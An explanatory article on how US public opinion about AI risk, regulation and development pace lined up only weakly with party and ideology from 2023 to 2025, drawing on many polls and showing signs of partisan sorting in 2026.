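# Why public attitudes to AI risk have been only weakly sorted by left and right

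## What does it mean for an issue to be sorted by left and right?

Public attitudes to AI risk are people's views on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do, from job losses to human extinction, and on how far governments should slow or regulate it. Political scientists use the word *sorting* for the process by which opinion on an issue comes to line up with ideology or party. In the United States, opinion on most contested issues follows a left-right line. For example, people who call themselves liberal probably want stricter gun laws and more action on climate change, while people who call themselves conservative probably do not. Between 2023 and 2025, a person's politics did little to predict their views on AI risk, though 2026 polls show gaps between the parties on some questions. How weak the link looks for AI depends a good deal on what one measures.

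### Ideology and party identification

Left-right ideology means where people place themselves between liberal (left) and conservative (right). Party identification means the party they say they belong to or lean towards. Pollsters ask about the two separately. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that, in about 13,000 interviews, 27% of adults called themselves Democrats, 27% Republicans and 45% independents. Most independents lean towards one party when pressed, and counting them with that party brings the totals for 2025 to 47% Democratic and 42% Republican. On ideology, 35% chose conservative, 33% moderate and 28% liberal.

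Answers about party and ideology overlap heavily, and more than they used to. In Gallup's interviews, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative and 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal, up from 58% and 25% in 1994. But the two don't always match. A retired steelworker might have voted Democratic since he joined his union, as his father did, and still call himself conservative, as 8% of the Democrats in Gallup's interviews did. Pew Research Center's *How liberal or conservative do Democrats and Republicans say they are?* uses a finer, eleven-point scale, on which a quarter of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, including those who only lean toward each party, chose the exact midpoint.

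Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, describe party and ideology as so highly correlated in modern America that researchers can hardly separate them. Calling oneself liberal or conservative may also mean less than it seems to. Kinder and Kalmoe, in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative*, argue that most Americans have no worked-out ideology. Consistent with this, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, found in 2004 survey data that 85% of self-declared Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative stand on abortion, affirmative action or health insurance. Few people, then, have a set of principles from which they could deduce a position on AI.

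Party gaps can also open for reasons that have little to do with left and right. In May 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew that inflation was a very big problem for the country. By April 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 55% and 74% (Gracia and Shepard 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). The 34-point gap had become a 19-point gap in the other direction, which could have happened without anyone's ideology changing.

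### Sorting and polarization

Polarization is opinion moving towards opposite extremes. If nearly everyone in an office wants the thermostat at 21 degrees, and a year later half want 18 and half want 25, the office has polarized. But if each camp makes up the same share of sales as of accounts, opinion hasn't sorted by department, because you still can't use someone's department to predict the temperature they want.

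Downey illustrates sorting in *Polarization and partisan sorting* with an example from school. In his first year of middle school, all the pupils took the same sports class, so the wrestlers and the basketball players were on average the same height. The next year, pupils chose their sport and tall ones tended to pick basketball. The basketball players were then taller on average than the wrestlers, even though only the grouping of the pupils had changed.

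The political scientist Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, puts invented numbers on the distinction, starting from an electorate of 300 people:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
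| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives |

In the second row there are no moderates left, but conservatives make up 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, as they did at the start, so comparing the two parties would not reveal the change. In the third row there are as many moderates as at the start, but the two parties have no views in common.

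Fiorina holds that the American public has mostly sorted and hardly polarized. Downey's analysis of fifteen questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, supports him. When Downey simulated an electorate in which the link between views and party stayed at its 1973 to 1985 level, the growing difference between the parties disappeared. But *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions change, cites an analysis by Ojer and colleagues in which the parties moved apart on key issues over thirty years. Sorting alone should also have made each party more uniform, but views within both became more mixed, especially among Democrats.

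An issue can sort because people adopt their party's view, because they leave a party whose view they dislike, or because older voters die and are replaced by younger ones with more consistent opinions. Fiorina reads the evidence as showing that people change their views more often than their party, with abortion as a possible exception. He also finds that politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public later. Convention delegates had begun to diverge on abortion before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to separate only after 1992. By that standard, a few years of weak sorting on AI would not be strange. But Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that partisans have moved apart across whole domains of policy rather than issue by issue. If they are right, a new issue could sort quickly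 once people saw it as part of a domain they already fight about.

### What an AI risk attitude includes

Polls on AI risk ask about general worry, the fear that AI could end human life, the pace of development, support for regulation, and trust in regulators. Answers to these questions may not all divide left and right in the same way. Questions about regulation touch on a long-standing disagreement between liberals and conservatives over how much government should do, while questions about extinction have no such history. Trust in regulators depends partly on who appoints them, so the partisan gap in trust could reverse when the presidency changes parties, as the gap in worry about inflation did.

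People do not hold one overall view of AI, so there are party gaps on particular questions rather than a single gap on AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis, found that many respondents endorsed both hopeful and fearful statements. Attitudes to regulation were more closely tied to politics among those who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the expectation that people on the left would prefer government regulation to self-regulation by companies, and found that ideology did not strongly predict views on any of the three dimensions of regulation it studied.

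### Three ways to measure sorting

The simplest measure of sorting is the gap between the percentages of two groups that give the same answer. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans say yes, the party gap is 10 points. An ideological gap compares liberals with conservatives in the same way. Because it leaves out the third of adults who call themselves moderate, it can make the whole public look more divided than it is.

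The correlation, written *r*, takes everyone in the sample into account. It runs from 0, where group membership tells you nothing about the answer, to 1 (or −1), where it tells you everything. For two groups of equal size and a yes/no question, it follows directly from the percentages:

r = (p1 − p2) / (2 × √(p(1 − p)))

Here p1 and p2 are the shares saying yes in each group, and p is the average of the two. The formula comes from scoring each person 1 or 0 for party and 1 or 0 for the answer. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is (p1 − p2)/4. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, which are 1/2 for party and √(p(1 − p)) for the answer, gives the formula for the correlation. The formula assumes the two groups are the same size, which is fair for American parties if independents who lean toward a party are counted with it. In Pew's April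 2026 sample, Republicans made up 46% and Democrats 48% on that basis.

Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that goes along with the difference between the groups. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) use the share of variance that party support explains to gauge how far parties line up with opinion in different countries.

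On the invented question, 60% of one party and 50% of the other say yes, so the average is 0.55. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by twice the square root of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.995, gives an *r* of about 0.10. Party therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance. If the split were 85% against 15%, the average would be 0.50, the denominator would be exactly 1, and *r* would be 0.70, so party would account for 49% of the variance.

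If you had to guess each person's answer to the first question, you would be right 55% of the time by always guessing yes, and knowing their party would not improve your score. On the second question, you would be right half the time without knowing their party and 85% of the time if you knew it.

Squaring correlations can make politics look like a weak predictor even on familiar issues. Baldassarri and Gelman examined 47 issues in American election surveys between 1972 and 2004 and found an average correlation of 0.17 with party identification and 0.22 with ideology. They describe the first figure as party predicting 17% of people's opinions, but it means that party explains about 3% of the variance. Economic issues were most closely linked to party, and foreign policy issues were least closely linked. The correlations were rising, by about 0.05 a decade for party, so the averages are a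 low benchmark for today. Downey's figures for the link between party and a whole set of views rise from about 0.15 in 1988 to almost 0.4 in 2018.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the correlation between a person's social and economic views was 0.54 in the United States, the highest of 96 countries, while the median country's was 0.01. An issue on which views don't line up with people's other political views therefore calls for some explanation in the United States, though it would be ordinary in most of the world.

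### When both majorities agree

A majority in each party can give the same answer while a large gap separates them. In Pew's April 2026 survey, 85% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans called the affordability of health care a very big problem, a gap of 25 points. AI regulation can produce the same pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said in early 2026 that government had done too little to regulate AI. That result is fairly called bipartisan, since most people in each party gave the same answer, but the parties were also 24 points apart. Press coverage of AI polls often reports only the agreement or only the gap.

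Near-unanimous questions pose the opposite problem, because they leave little room for a gap. If 95% of all respondents say yes, two equal groups can differ by at most ten points, with 100% of one and 90% of the other saying yes. That gap would give an *r* of about 0.23, more than twice what ten points gave in the earlier example, because dissent is so rare and all of it comes from one side. Usually such questions show almost no gap. In a table of poll results by party in a teaching guide from Washington University in St. Louis, 91% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats say free speech is important. Few people would conclude from this that Americans agree about what speech to allow. We would learn about as little about party differences on AI from a poll asking whether it should be safe.

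### How large the gaps usually are

On thoroughly sorted issues, the parties differ by about 40 to just over 60 points. The table compares some of these issues with questions on which the parties differ less. The correlations and shares of variance are calculated with the formula above, assuming the parties are equal in size and ignoring the sign.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | r | Variance | Source |
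|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor stricter gun laws | 88% | 26% | 62 | 0.63 | 39% | WashU |
| Climate change is a very big problem | 63% | 14% | 49 | 0.50 | 25% | Gracia and Shepard |
| Illegal immigration is a very big problem | 17% | 60% | 43 | 0.44 | 20% | Gracia and Shepard |
| Gun violence is a very big problem | 68% | 27% | 41 | 0.41 | 17% | Gracia and Shepard |
| Health care costs are a very big problem | 85% | 60% | 25 | 0.28 | 8% | Gracia and Shepard |
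| Money in politics is a very big problem | 79% | 70% | 9 | 0.10 | 1% | Gracia and Shepard |
| The budget deficit is a very big problem | 66% | 62% | 4 | 0.04 | under 1% | Gracia and Shepard |

The size of the gap also depends on what the question asks. On guns, the parties differ by 41 points on how big a problem gun violence is and by 62 on the law. The climate gap is also a little wider on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action in March 2026, and that the gap on that question has not been under 51 points in a decade. AI and climate should therefore be compared on the same kind of question, whether about worry or policy. Sampling error matters for the smallest gaps in the table. Pew's margin of error for each party was a little over two points, so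 a four-point gap is only just distinguishable from none.

### Four explanations for a weak link

One explanation is *salience*, the attention and importance people give an issue. If most people have thought little about AI, many of their survey answers are *non-attitudes*, made up on the spot, and will not line up with party or anything else. A second explanation is that *elite cues*, the signals by which politicians and prominent allies show supporters which position their side holds, have been missing or contradictory on AI. A third is that the arguments may be *cross-cutting*, so that worries about jobs, children, corporate power or competition with China attract and repel people on both sides. The last is that neither *party coalition*, the groups, donors, activists and voters that give a party its lasting support, has yet made a position on AI its own. In July 2026, when Pew Research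 Center asked whose AI policies people agreed with, 51% answered neither party's.

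## How weak was the link between 2023 and 2025?

### Worry about AI

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The sample was 5,023 adults, and each party's figure includes the independents who lean towards it. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in 2023, by 59% to 46%, and in November 2021, by 45% to 31%.

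Democrats and Republicans were therefore equally concerned in 2025 because their trends crossed that year. Democratic concern rose by 20 points in four years, while Republican concern rose by 14 points and then fell by nine. If both parties had continued at their 2023–2025 pace, Democratic concern would have been about eight points higher than Republican concern by mid-2026.

The crossing may be partly due to the change of president in January 2025, since worry about inflation switched sides in the same way. The change could explain the fall in concern among Republicans, but it fits the Democrats less well, because their concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president.

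Even the widest of these gaps, 14 points in 2021, was small for American politics. By the formula given earlier, it gives an *r* of 0.14, so party accounted for about 2% of the variance in people's answers.

Other pollsters asked about harm differently, and most of their results fit Pew's. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a July 2023 finding by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, that 68% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were concerned about AI. By 2025 the Republican lead had gone. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an early April poll of 1,562 adults, 50% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

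In the same week, YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults for UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025). In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, the pollsters Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. If each party made up about 400 respondents, a gap would have to reach roughly seven points to exceed sampling error, so this seven-point gap is borderline.

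The University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a larger survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Those figures include everyone who chose the middle of five options, so the parties had little room to differ. But they hardly differed on the stronger answers either: 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two.

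One poll from 2023 doesn't fit the pattern of a Republican lead. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults online about AI and weighted the results to match the population. It estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and found little variation between demographic groups. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. That difference probably has more to do with climate change, which Democrats picked far more often, leaving more Republicans to choose something else.

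These surveys compared parties, but attitudes could in principle be more strongly linked to ideology. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about sixteen possible harms, from job losses to AI systems that suffer. In *Study Report*, Travis M. averaged each person's sixteen answers and tried to predict the average from twelve traits. Three of these traits were how conservative people were overall, fiscally and socially. None of the three had a significant effect, and all twelve traits together explained 8% of the variance.

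That is decent evidence against a strong link but poor evidence against a modest one, because the three political measures overlap so much that a regression containing all of them can miss an effect they share. Travis M. also looked at the sixteen harms one at a time. More conservative people were less concerned about inequality caused by AI (*r* = −0.22) and about AI bias and discrimination (*r* = −0.16), two subjects the left and right have argued about for decades. Conservatism had no notable correlation with concern about the other fourteen, but Travis M. treated any correlation weaker than 0.15 as negligible. Pew's 2021 party gap would have fallen just below that threshold.

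### Support for developing AI

Views of AI differed by party before ChatGPT existed. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe gave 2,000 American adults a short definition of AI and asked whether they supported its development (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Overall, 41% did and 22% were opposed. Zhang and Dafoe then used a regression to estimate how much support varied with each trait among people who were otherwise similar on the traits measured. Party mattered about as much as gender or education. Democrats were 0.20 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the answers spread) more supportive than Republicans. Men were 0.17 more supportive than women, and college graduates 0.18 more than people with no more than a high school education. The gap between people with and without programming experience was larger, with those who had it 0.30 more supportive.

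Pew's figures for 2021 and 2023 also show Democrats less worried than Republicans. Dreksler and colleagues summarize the American polls of those years by saying that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to oppose AI and also more likely to oppose regulating it.

By May 2024 the partisan difference was hard to detect. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 adults and scored their support for developing AI from 1 to 7. Compared with people who belonged to neither party, Republicans scored 0.08 points higher and Democrats 0.05 points higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. On a seven-point scale of concern about eight possible outcomes, such as faked photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, threats to jobs and conscious robots, Republicans scored 0.03 points higher and Democrats 0.01 points lower. The differences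 between men and women were larger, with women scoring 0.27 points higher on concern and 0.36 points lower on support.

The analysis may understate the role of party. Palm and colleagues held constant people's trust in science, their belief in caution about new technology and their view of how much freedom Silicon Valley should have. If Republicans and Democrats differ on those things, controlling for them will have removed part of any party difference from the estimate. Still, the near-zero results are consistent with Pew's, which had the parties 13 points apart in 2023 and level in 2025. The issue may have been mildly partisan at first and become less so by 2025.

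Two other results are weak evidence of a stronger link. *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 book chapter by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, found that conservatives were slightly more favourable to AI than people on the left, the reverse of the early American tilt. The respondents were about 5,400 volunteers in Toronto, surveyed in June and July 2023, and 78% of those who gave an ideology placed themselves left of centre. The coefficients for ideology were 0.039 for supporting the use of AI and 0.079 for wanting to encourage it. Ideology and the answers were both measured in standard deviations, so ideology explained well under 1% of the variance.

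Support for using AI among the Toronto voters also did not follow the parties' order from left to right. It was lowest among voters for the left-wing New Democrats and the right-wing People's Party, though the sample included only 76 People's Party voters. It was highest among voters for the centre-left Liberals. Mansell and colleagues suggest that populist voters on both sides may fear losing their jobs to automation.

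The other result is the widest political gap in GovAI's review. The public relations firm Edelman reported in 2024 that 53% of right-leaning Americans rejected innovations, compared with 12% of left-leaning Americans. But Edelman's figure combines AI with green energy, gene-based medicine and genetically modified food. Green energy divides the parties on its own, so we can learn little about attitudes to AI from the 41-point gap.

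### Regulation and regulators

The parties differed more on regulation than on worry, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the exact question. The table below draws on three 2023 polls in GovAI's review, the UMass poll and a separate March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults. It also includes a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which asked 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 about proposals before Congress. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* gives that survey's results by party. The correlations are again absolute values and assume parties of equal size.

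| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Favour a federal agency for AI like the one for food and drugs | 55% | 36% | 19 | 0.19 | Dreksler and colleagues |
| July 2023 | Favour regulating AI federally, as with food and drugs | 71% | 41% | 30 | 0.30 | Dreksler and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Support President Biden's executive order on AI | 78% | 64% | 14 | 0.15 | Dreksler and colleagues |
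| March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 | 0.18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| March 2025 | Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 33% | 21 | 0.21 | Anderson and Bishop |
| April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 | 0.12 | Eichen and colleagues |
| July–August 2025 | AI that makes decisions, as in hiring, must first pass a government test | 81% | 84% | 3 | 0.04 | Government Technology |
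| July–August 2025 | Seek a treaty banning autonomous AI weapons | 77% | 75% | 2 | 0.02 | Government Technology |

The 30-point gap of July 2023 was not weak by ordinary standards. Its correlation of 0.30 is well above Baldassarri and Gelman's average of 0.17 for party, about the same as the correlation for health care costs in 2026, and less than half the correlation for gun laws. Anyone who had asked only this question in 2023 would have concluded that AI was becoming a normal partisan issue.

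In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that Democrats were more likely than others to want an agency like the Food and Drug Administration for AI, which 70% of adults supported. It found no political difference over a pause on some kinds of AI research, which 51% supported and 25% opposed. Its researchers suggest that people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement.

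Conservatives supported bans on advanced AI slightly more than liberals did. For *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 about slowing AI down and about banning its most advanced forms, such as AI smarter than humans. They measured political orientation from very liberal to very conservative and controlled for age, gender, income, education, race and exposure to AI. The coefficient for political orientation was 0.02 for slowing AI down, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.11 for bans. Both are in standard deviations, so political orientation explained at most about 1% of the variance in support for bans.

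Conservatives seem to have favoured bans because they saw more danger in AI, which fits Pew's figures for the same summer. In further regressions by Bullock and colleagues, adding people's trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself barely changed the coefficient for bans, which went from 0.11 to 0.10. Adding how much risk they saw in AI cut it to 0.04, which was no longer significant. In 2023, a conservative could be more afraid of AI than a liberal and still not want a new federal agency to deal with it.

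The Maryland results show how far the party gap could shrink when the question named a particular use of AI. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support testing before use, government audits of systems already in use (82% to 78%) and a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements (83% to 78%). Support was high, but it still left room for a large gap, since the parties could have been 35 points apart on testing with the same average of about 82%. People may judge a proposed new agency by their general view of government, but judge checks on hiring software by their view of hiring software.

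The UMass poll falls between these cases. Eichen and colleagues had expected a partisan divide over strict regulation, but concluded from majorities of 66% and 54% that the parties were "of one mind". That phrase understates a 12-point gap. They also report that party made no significant difference after controlling for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age. But party and ideology overlap, so controlling for ideology removes much of what party could explain. The result also leaves open whether ideology itself was linked to views on regulation. In an earlier study that GovAI's reviewers cite, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023) found that more conservative people were slightly less likely to support regulating AI.

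Trust in regulators was partisan by early 2025. In Pew's March survey, two months into President Trump's second term, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, and Democrats trusted the EU more than the United States. Majorities in both parties distrusted China, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. Republicans had been less keen than Democrats on federal regulation in 2023, so their greater trust in federal regulators two years later probably reflected which administration was in charge. Support for Biden's executive order in October 2023, which was 14 points higher among Democrats, fits that explanation.

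Politicians may have been more sorted by party than voters were. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican officials were significantly less supportive of government regulation of AI (regression coefficient −0.363). If Fiorina is right that politicians sort before the public does, this divide is what we would expect to see at an early stage of sorting.

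### Politics compared with gender, age and education

Gender predicted how people felt about AI better than politics did in every American survey from these years that allows a direct comparison. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. The education gap is between people with and without a four-year degree in the Quinnipiac poll, and between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education in the Wisconsin poll.

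| Question | Party gap | Gender gap | Education gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 4 | 14 | 12 | Quinnipiac University |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 2 | 6 | 0 | Eom and colleagues |
| I support federal funding for AI research | 10 | 14 | 19 | Eom and colleagues |
| I support industry funding for AI research | 4 | 15 | 21 | Eom and colleagues |

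Women were more worried and less supportive on all four questions. In regressions on the survey by Bullock and colleagues, being a woman had a larger coefficient than political orientation, both for slowing AI down (0.14 against 0.02) and for bans (0.17 against 0.11). In the Clearer Thinking data, being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits out of twelve with a notable effect on overall concern. Party probably mattered more than gender for views on a federal agency, since none of these gender gaps comes near the 30 points that separated the parties in July 2023.

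Income divided people more than anything else in the Quinnipiac poll. In households earning under $50,000 a year, 59% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% in households earning over $200,000. That 29-point gap was seven times the party gap on the same question.

Age was a less dependable predictor. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 51% of Americans over 55 expected AI to do more harm than good, against 27% of those aged 18 to 34. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, the youngest adults were the most alarmed: 57% of those aged 18 to 25 called AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The two questions differ, but the age gap may have reversed over this period, much as the party gap did. Education made a considerable difference to views on research funding but none to perceived risk.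 Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found mixed evidence on gender, age and education.

Politics was one weak predictor among several. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, all the background traits together, including politics, explained 8% of the variance in support for slowing AI down and 6% in support for bans. Adding trust and perceived risk raised both figures to 46%, but this does little to explain why people support these policies, because fearing AI and wanting to slow it down are nearly the same attitude. Mansell and colleagues similarly criticize studies that explain support for AI by people's optimism about technology, because this leaves open why some people are optimistic.

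## Did sorting begin in 2026?

Sorting probably began in 2026 on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is developing, but not on whether it needs controlling. The most direct evidence is a YouGov question, asked since 2023, about how concerned Americans are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were very or somewhat concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

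### Concern about extinction

By the formula given earlier, the correlation between ideology and concern about extinction went from −0.03 in 2023 to 0.17 in 2026, so ideology accounted for almost none of the variance in 2023 and about 3% in 2026. That calculation assumes equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and leaves out moderates. If moderates are a third of the public and their answers fall halfway between, including them lowers the 2026 correlation to about 0.14. Either value is somewhat weaker than the average of 0.22 that Baldassarri and Gelman found for political issues.

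Liberals' concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' ended where it had started. Conservatives may still have grown less worried and then more worried again in between, because concern among the whole public fell and then recovered. It was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. It had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to another YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, and was back at 45% by the spring of 2026.

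In the spring survey, YouGov (2026) put the question to 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned. This four-point party gap is not directly comparable with the 17-point ideological gap five months later, because many Democrats are not liberals. September's ideological gap would correspond to a party gap of about 11 points, given the overlap between party and ideology in Gallup's interviews and assuming moderates again fall halfway. With 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans in the spring sample, sampling error on the gap was about ten points either way, so the true gap could already have been that large. It could also have opened over the summer.

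Other pollsters' questions about catastrophe are consistent with a switch in which side is more worried, from Trump's voters in 2023 to Democrats in 2026. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% of those who had voted for Joe Biden thought AI posed risks to civilization. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 52% of Kamala Harris's voters and 47% of Trump's were concerned about AI ending humanity. In an earlier survey of 2,177 adult citizens, in February and March 2026, YouGov asked about *any* technology ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. These questions differ too much to compare the sizes of the gaps.

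Worry about extinction had also become common by the autumn. Quinnipiac University reported on 30 September that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. YouGov's lower figures are probably partly due to its wording, since it is easier to be concerned that AI *could potentially threaten* humanity than that it *will* end it.

### Pace and seriousness

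Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast, although most people in both parties say so. In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 adult citizens for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap looked much wider in late September, when the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. In that survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026).

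The two polls don't establish that the gap grew by ten points over the summer. YouGov surveys volunteers who have signed up to its panel, while NORC recruits a random sample of households. The polls also seem to have handled unsure respondents differently. In YouGov's poll, 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly and about 11% gave none of the three answers about pace. In NORC's, 8% said too slowly and almost everyone chose an answer. With party samples of the usual size, sampling error alone could produce most of a ten-point difference between the two gaps.

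The overall share of adults who said AI was advancing too quickly barely changed between February and September. In February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of 5,119 adults held this view. YouGov found 63% in July, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The party gap may have widened over those months, but the public as a whole grew no more anxious about AI's speed.

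The largest party gap on risk itself comes from another *Economist* poll, conducted on 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The correlation is 0.24, so party accounts for about 6% of the variance in answers. Less than a year earlier, in the University of Wisconsin survey, the parties were only two points apart on whether AI was very or extremely risky for society.

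That difference is in the strongest answer only, but the spring data offer little evidence that Democrats simply choose stronger words than Republicans for the same level of concern. When YouGov asked about extinction in April, 21% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were *very* concerned, and 25% and 22% expected AI's effects on society to be *very* negative. If word choice explained the difference, those gaps should have been wider too. A real change between April and September fits better, although asking about "risks" in general rather than a particular harm may also have contributed.

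On both of YouGov's *Economist* questions, independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Republicans therefore stood apart from the rest of the public, even though the shift on extinction had come from liberals.

Opinion may sort by party on whether to slow AI before it does on whether AI is dangerous, because a Republican can accept the danger and still not want AI slowed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September poll for Politico in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

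### Regulation and trust in regulators

The party gap on regulation was already 30 points in July 2023, and no 2026 result on the subject is as wide. The gap's size in 2026 depended on whether pollsters asked what government should do or how well it had done so far.

In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who answered "too little" differed by 24 points. At the end of March, YouGov asked whether AI should be more regulated, less regulated or neither. 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a gap of six points.

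Republicans account for nearly all of this difference. In the Annenberg survey, 38% of them said government had done about the right amount, yet in YouGov's survey only 11% wanted no change in regulation. Some Republicans seem to have been defending a Republican administration's record while also wanting stricter rules. Most of the remaining disagreement on YouGov's question was about degree, with 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanting AI to be *much* more regulated.

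The parties were further apart on who should make the rules. In the same YouGov survey, 43% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. Three in ten in each party were unsure, so the gap could still grow or shrink considerably.

Gottfried and colleagues report that Democrats had by then become less confident than Republicans in the government to regulate AI effectively, whereas Republicans had been the more sceptical party under Biden. Among all adults, 67% had little or no such confidence, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly.

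Partisan trust of this kind extends well beyond AI. In its February and March survey, YouGov asked whom people trusted to use *technology* responsibly. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US government (50% to 29%) and the military (77% to 47%), while Democrats were more likely to trust news organizations (64% to 36%). People were probably judging the institution more than its use of technology. The reversal in confidence is therefore poor evidence of sorting on AI risk.

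### Where the parties moved together or stayed close

Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence against the parties having moved apart in general, because 1,241 people answered both and the researchers kept each person's party label fixed. Between the first survey and the second, in June and July, the party gap in the share saying there is "too little" regulation of AI went from 24 to 22 points. The gap in the share expecting AI to affect the country negatively went from seven points to five.

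Opposition to new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, changed much more. The share of adults who opposed one in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 18 to 15 points. People can evidently change their minds about AI quickly without sorting by party.

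Changes of two or three points in a party gap are well within sampling error, so these surveys don't show that the parties converged. But they make a rapid divergence in the first half of 2026 unlikely, at least on these questions. Interviewing ended on 19 July, two months before the polls that found the widest gaps on risk and pace.

Even in September, Democrats and Republicans agreed on some goals for government. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be high priorities, and Labow reports that the shares were similar in both parties. Similar shares of each party also prioritized promoting innovation, but the parties differed on minimizing environmental harm and on competing with other countries.

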